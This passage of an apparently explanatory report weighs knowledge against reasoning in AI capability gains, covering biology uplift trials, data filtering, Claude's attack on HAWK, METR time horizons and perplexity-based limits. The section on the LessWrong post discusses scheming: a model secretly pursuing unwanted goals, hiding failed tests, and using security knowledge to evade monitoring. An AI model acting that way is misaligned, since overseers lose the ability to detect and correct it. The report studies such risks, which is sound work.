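So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

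The participants had also taken a test of nonverbal reasoning. Higher scorers were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and this relationship was almost as strong among participants with models as among those without. If the models had done most of the reasoning, the participants' own ability would probably have mattered less. The trial was too small to rule out a modest weakening of the relationship.

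The usual explanation for the disappointing result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers very different abilities. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells. But almost no one completed the core tasks, so a project can be hard even when the individual skills are easy to learn.

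Planning was an obstacle as well as hands-on skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations and notebooks of the participants with models. One task began with a choice of materials and method that participants could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people who got this far, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right materials. But many of the 56 had requested several options, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 completed the task, or 41%. Dividing by 56 instead gives 21%. The higher figure may overstate the novices' manual skill, because people who planned well may also have worked more carefully.

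The participants had access to the information needed for this choice. A model had to work out which materials would fit the goal, which is closer to reasoning than to recalling a rare fact. So even a task that safety policies would count as reproducing known work failed partly because the models of the time reasoned badly about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written requests better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, even if the models' knowledge of biological facts had hardly grown.

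The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these results with those of Zhang, Knight and colleagues and suggests that uplift may be much greater in digital analysis than in physical work. The two studies used different people and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from the laboratory itself.

### Help for experts

Experts already have the manual skills and much of the knowledge that novices lack, so their results are more relevant to new weapons. The summary *CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had probably crossed the known-weapons threshold, partly because it could give specific information that saved even experts substantial time.

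Saving an expert time is different from supplying an idea the expert would never have had. Anthropic's 2026 system card for the model (the developer's description of its abilities and risks) also covers trials in which biologists with doctorates wrote protocols. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, so specialists can benefit too, but graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. The gain could have come from facts in neighbouring fields, better reasoning or faster work, and we can't tell which from the total scores.

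Harmless research offers some evidence that models can propose new ideas. OpenAI and a biosecurity start-up, Red Queen Bio, had GPT-5 improve the efficiency of a standard laboratory procedure. Over several rounds of experiments, the model introduced what OpenAI describes as a novel mechanism. The model could use the laboratory results to see which of its ideas had worked, so this success combined knowledge and reasoning with a form of search. The goal was also narrow and easy to measure. Developing a new weapon would involve many linked problems, and progress on most of them would be harder to measure.

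### Keeping biological knowledge out of a model

If knowledge makes a model dangerous, a model that never learned the relevant facts should be safer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove biology that could help with weapons as well as ordinary research. This filtering removes one subject and leaves nearly everything else, whereas training on old books removes a century of knowledge at once.

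The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subject and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted relearning it through up to 300 million tokens of further training on biothreat-related text. Developers more often train a finished model to withhold dangerous information, but a few dozen steps of further training can usually undo that. The difference makes sense if refusal training leaves the facts in the model's weights, while filtering keeps them out.

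However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their input, for instance through a search tool. They had lost the facts but could still reason with them, which is good evidence that knowledge and reasoning can be separated. This is also a practical weakness of filtering, because many people use models that can search the internet.

Models of this size are poor at long chains of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much stronger model could work out what the filter had removed. The tests also measured mainly knowledge. A model can't derive an arbitrary experimental result from general principles, however well it reasons, but it might find another way to reach the same practical goal.

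### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar in cybersecurity with a far more capable model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing it in October. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

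The unfiltered version gained 57.5 points over the predecessor, and the filtered one kept 48 of them, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the material that Moonshot removed. The filter's effect looks larger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. On a harder test, where the unfiltered model scored nearer the middle of the scale, the same filter might have lowered its score by many more points.

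The remaining 81% can't all be attributed to reasoning. A model that understands how a program works can look for mistakes in it without having read about attacks, but understanding programs takes a great deal of knowledge, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Bug reports, security patches and advice on defending systems also describe vulnerabilities, and filtering all of them out would damage the model's ordinary programming. Some cyberattack material may also have slipped through.

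Trial and error could also explain part of the score. In a hacking test, a model can usually see whether an attack has worked, so even one with mediocre judgement can keep trying until something succeeds. The filtered model might have needed more attempts for each success, and a final score wouldn't show this. The predecessor's 33% doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, since model generations usually also differ in general training data, reinforcement learning and often size.

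Moonshot could repeat the test with the removed material included in the filtered model's input. If the score returned to about 90%, missing facts would explain most of the loss. If it stayed near 81%, the model would more likely lack practised methods, which are harder to pick up from a few pages of text. Limiting both versions to the same small number of attempts would show how much their scores depended on search. The test should also use vulnerabilities discovered after both versions were trained, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench.

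Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology because a program's behavior follows from its code, which a model can read, run and alter. Many details affect how a virus behaves in a laboratory, and nobody can calculate them, so a model that hasn't learned them usually can't work them out. Filtering is also less secure once others can retrain the model. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Anyone with enough computing power can now try to teach the model what Moonshot left out, and nobody has shown that Moonshot's filtering resists this as well as the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* did.

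### The attack on HAWK

Cryptography provides a clearer case of a model finding something nobody knew. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength.

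Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁹. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and PostQuantum.com reports that its designers withdrew it the next day.

The model can't have recalled this attack from a published paper, because the reviewers would have known about it too, but it could have built the attack from published methods. HAWK's security rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have spent decades developing methods to attack such problems. A model that knows all these methods can try each one on a new design, adapt those that nearly work and combine them. An attack built from known methods would still be a real discovery, as the disproof of Erdős's unit distance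 conjecture was.

The cost suggests that search played a large part. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, or nearly $1,700 an hour. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical proof in OpenAI's October release cost at most about $330 an hour. The two models' prices may differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Claude was trying several approaches at once. This is especially useful in cryptography, because a computer can often test an idea on a smaller version of the problem within minutes.

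Two years of review is also less reassuring because few people specialise in this kind of mathematics, and they had other candidate schemes to examine. Some of them might have found the attack if they had spent the same effort on HAWK alone. The researcher who worked with Claude may also have supplied some of the direction. Anthropic could measure how much direction mattered by giving weaker models the central idea and seeing whether they can complete the attack, as Xiao Ma did for the unit distance conjecture.

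The HAWK result shows that a model can find a serious weakness that specialists had missed, so a policy that only restricts access to known attacks would not be enough. It is much weaker evidence that the same model could help design a new biological weapon. A failed attack on a signature scheme takes a little computing time, but a failed biology experiment can take weeks, and a model that relies on many attempts loses most of its advantage when each attempt is that slow.

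## How the difference changes forecasts

AI companies need safeguards in place before a model becomes dangerously capable, so they have to forecast what the next models will be able to do. The forecast depends heavily on why recent models improved. One explanation, the knowledge hypothesis, is that they improved mainly by storing more facts and methods, while the reasoning hypothesis is that they mainly got better at deriving things they haven't stored. Few people hold either view in its pure form.

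### What each hypothesis predicts

If models improve mainly by storing more, they need more and more text to learn rarer facts, and at some point developers run out. Developers can generate new material instead, which is easy in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Ability should therefore improve faster in those fields than in others, such as judging which research question is worth asking.

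If models improve mainly by reasoning better, training in a few fields should help in many others. A company that trained a model on mathematics and code might find that the model had also become better at diagnosing a failed virology experiment. Some fields would gain less, because they depend more on facts that can't be reasoned out, such as the year an organization was founded. But a developer couldn't assume that a model was weak in a field just because it had no special training there.

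| | Gains mainly from stored knowledge | Gains mainly from general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Where ability rises | Where training material exists or developers can generate it | In most fields, including ones nobody trained for |
| When text runs short | Progress slows | Progress can continue |
| Dangerous abilities | Filtering the training data holds them back | They can appear without dangerous training material |

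### Extrapolating to longer tasks

Suppose two developers start with the same model, which recalls each fact and gets each reasoning step right 80% of the time. It correctly answers 41% of questions that require two facts and two steps. One developer improves the model's knowledge and the other improves its reasoning, producing models A and B from the earlier example. Both now score 58%, so a forecaster who plots the scores sees the same 17-point rise for each.

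On tasks that need two facts and ten steps, the original model succeeded 7% of the time, while model A succeeds 10% of the time and model B 38%. The forecaster would be badly wrong about one of them and could not tell which from the scores. If the longer tasks needed ten facts and two steps instead, the success rates of A and B would be reversed.

The best-known trend for longer tasks comes from METR, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to each model's results to estimate its chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. In early 2025 the longest horizon was about 50 minutes, and METR estimated that horizons had been doubling every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026)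 reports that by November 2026 leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

Even well-informed forecasters expected slower progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, Cotra already considered this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure of a work week, or about 40 hours, is near that 80th percentile. *METR Time Horizons* forecast growth of about tenfold a year, slowing in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't arrived by November.

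A steady fall in errors is enough to make a model's horizon, the length of task it can complete, grow exponentially. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of completing about 13 steps in a row. At 97.5% it can complete about 27, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. The same calculation works for facts, since a model that halves the share of facts it lacks can handle tasks that need twice as many. Exponential growth in the horizon could therefore come from either better reasoning or broader knowledge.

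METR's tasks can't easily separate breadth of knowledge from reasoning skill. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* (2025) points out that the short tasks tend to be easy and need little specialised knowledge (a web search, for example), while the long ones need much more knowledge and problem-solving. In the formula, m and k rise together, so nobody can estimate p and r separately.

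The trend in time horizons holds up fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people differ from one another, a true horizon could be 2.3 times longer or shorter than the estimate. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could still bias the doubling time.

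A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some earlier growth in time horizons may have been easier to achieve for this reason. But leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this can't explain the growth since then.

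### The argument that models are mostly crystallized intelligence

A 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, defends a moderate version of the knowledge hypothesis. Its author accepts that models do more than repeat their training text and that there is no sharp line between crystallized and fluid intelligence, but thinks training is much better at building the crystallized kind. The author thinks models have very weak fluid intelligence compared with humans who are equally capable in the areas the models trained on. The author had once expected that a model matching people on the SAT, an American college admissions test, would be generally intelligent, but models went on to do very well on the test while remaining mediocre at many other tasks.

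If this is right, progress could slow when general-purpose text runs short, which the research group Epoch AI expects between 2026 and 2032. Companies would then have to collect or generate data field by field, starting with the fields that matter most to them. The author sees only about a 20% chance that this will seriously slow AI progress, so the post is a case for watching the possibility.

The author also warns against extending METR's trend to open-ended research. Companies train their models hardest on programming and AI research, so scores there could rise much faster than the ability to do whatever a new project turns out to need. A model with a one-month horizon might still work like an excellent team of assistants rather than a senior researcher. People would still have to choose the experiments, and the experiments would take as long as before. If choosing and running experiments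 takes 40% of a project's time, the project would go only 2.5 times faster (1/0.4) even if models did everything else instantly.

Weak fluid intelligence might reduce the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want while appearing to cooperate. The author suggests that successful scheming may need very good general reasoning. A scheming model would have to work out how its developers monitor it, what they would notice and how to keep up the deception in situations it had never practised. Ordinary training text contains few worked examples of how to do this.

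This is plausible for long, elaborate schemes but much less so for simple ones. A model that has practised hiding failed tests during reinforcement learning could do it again without any new insight. Models also know a lot about computer security, which would help them evade monitoring.

Commenters pointed out that language models' weak fluid intelligence could be dangerous later on. If the models learn inefficiently, companies have a strong reason to look for a method that needs less data and energy. Once someone found one, ability could jump, because the computing power would already be in place. Much current safety research is about language models and relies on the next systems resembling them, so its results might not apply to the new systems. The author agrees and expects a more efficient approach to come eventually. On this view, slow progress now is little evidence of how safe the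 following years will be.

Another reply is that models are improving in many areas at once, which suggests that some of what they learn is general skill. The post's author lists this as evidence against the post's argument. One commenter added that training on varied tasks may teach models general methods for exploring a problem and updating on what they find. These methods are knowledge by this report's definition, but they would apply to new fields much as reasoning skill would.

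### What the results of late 2026 favour

Several results fit the reasoning hypothesis. Scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its gain in hacking after Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

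That evidence comes largely from fields where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four measures, including METR's time horizon for software tasks and an index of mathematics problems. The knowledge hypothesis predicts rapid gains in such fields, because developers can generate endless practice material for them. Search could produce the same pattern, because repeated attempts are more useful when a computer can check them. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a better test because they are new to the model, though developers may have trained it on similar ones.

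Models seem less impressive on work that can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They had plenty of general knowledge, so poor judgement seems the likelier cause, though they may also not have known the unwritten standards that Epoch's staff learn on the job.

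GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard in that test, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index. This is a real example of the problem of models A and B. Epoch's test doesn't show whether the gap comes from knowledge, reasoning or something else, such as persistence.

These results measure how good models are at open-ended work, but the hypotheses differ on how fast models will improve at it, so one round of testing can't decide between them. If scores on Epoch's tasks rose as quickly over the next year as scores in mathematics, that would support the reasoning hypothesis, even if the models still fell short of employees. If mathematics scores kept rising quickly while scores on Epoch's tasks barely moved, that would support the knowledge hypothesis. Measuring the trend is also getting harder, as METR's staff acknowledge in their November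 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### When discoveries become stored knowledge

The prediction that progress slows when text runs short assumes that people write the text. Cotton-Barratt, who defined crystallized intelligence as what a system achieves with very little thinking, describes a loop in which the system produces its own material to learn from. It uses what it knows to think through a problem or try something out, observes the result, and adds what it learned to its knowledge, which lets it take on harder problems.

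AlphaGo's networks learned this way, first from human games and then from games the program played against itself. Cotton-Barratt thought the language models of early 2025 were on the borderline of completing such a loop. They lacked clear feedback on which of their ideas were good and had far more possible ideas to search through than a Go program has moves.

The loop can greatly reduce the work needed to solve a long problem, even if the system's reasoning never improves. Suppose a solver gets each step right 80% of the time, and a problem takes 30 steps. It will get all 30 right in only about one of every 800 attempts, so it will need roughly 24,000 steps on average. If it can instead check its result after every three steps and keep it if it is right, each three-step stage succeeds 51% of the time and takes about two attempts. The whole problem then takes about 60 steps. The solver can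 also store the result and start the next problem from there.

This loop, in which a model builds on its own earlier results, depends on a reliable way to check them and on knowing which intermediate results are worth having. Mathematics now has a reliable check. In OpenAI's October release, one proof about equations relied on two other new results by the same model. In research on companies or diseases, a wrong result can go undetected for a long time and introduce errors into all the work built on it. The loop should therefore run much faster in some fields than in others. The knowledge hypothesis predicts the same unevenness, but with a slowdown that the loop should not have.

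Cotton-Barratt imagines a model that reasons about as well as those of 2025 but has learned everything civilisation would discover in the next few hundred years. It would be enormously useful, and dangerous in the wrong hands, without reasoning any better than its predecessors. The opposite case would be a brilliant reasoner that knew only what people knew in the year 600. Cotton-Barratt thinks it quite plausible that AI could transform the world through accumulated discoveries before its fluid intelligence far exceeds ours.

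In a second loop, a system discovers better ways of building AI and so improves its own fluid intelligence. Cotton-Barratt expects many rounds of ordinary discovery to come before each such upgrade. A forecaster therefore can't rule out a jump in reasoning just because progress so far has come from knowledge. AI companies already worry about this loop. Anthropic has announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

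### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a single number for tracking how capable models are becoming. When a model reads an unfamiliar text, it gives a probability to each possible next token. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_N) / N.

Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss", and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and 0.76 means 47%.

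In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements and argued that they should inform shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

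That range may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

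Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

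| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Such a limit could also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

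Loss corresponds roughly to Cotton-Barratt's crystallized intelligence, since it measures how well a model predicts without writing a chain of thought. It also reflects some reasoning, because predicting the next line of a program can take some inference within a single pass. And it misses things other than reasoning skill, such as the new methods that reinforcement learning stores and the extra time o3 had to think compared with GPT-4o. Two models with the same loss can have different strengths, since factual recall and programming improve at different rates with size and data. A limit on loss would therefore hold back knowledge more than reasoning, but it wouldn't separate them cleanly.

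Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3-point annual rise for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The true share could be anywhere from 35% to 75%, and companies under a limit would probably put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

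The balance also changes over time. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining, in the shift to reasoning models. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed most of that progress. Pretraining then began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3, an important change in 2026 that a forecast ignoring loss would have missed. Lower loss also came with greater capability at Anthropic. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the company's unreleased November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2.

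A company could also game the measure. Ivanov's example is a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. More practical tricks might raise a company's reported figure without making its model weaker. Even without such tricks, figures from different companies aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

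Kaplan proposes three measures in place of a single limit: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover far more of what makes a model dangerous, but most of them come after the model already exists. Loss can be measured during pretraining, so it could still serve as a warning that the other tests will soon be needed.

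### When only the outcome matters

One could object that the difference between knowledge and reasoning doesn't matter for risk. If a model can help someone build a weapon, the harm is the same whether the model remembered the steps or worked them out. O'Shei (2026) argues similarly in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* and calls for tests of what models do in isolated environments, because perplexity can't be used to predict what an agent will do with access to real systems.

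The objection holds when a company can test the finished model on the dangerous task itself, with realistic users, tools and numbers of attempts. If novices succeed with the model's help, the company should restrict it without waiting to find out why, since the explanation wouldn't change the decision.

Forecasting from a test score alone fails when the test differs from the dangerous task. Nobody can ask volunteers to build a new biological weapon, so companies have to infer the danger from safer tasks. Models A and B show how two equal scores can lead to opposite conclusions about harder tasks. Nobody can test the next model, because it doesn't exist yet. Whether a score comes from knowledge or reasoning also affects which safeguards will work, such as filtering the training data.
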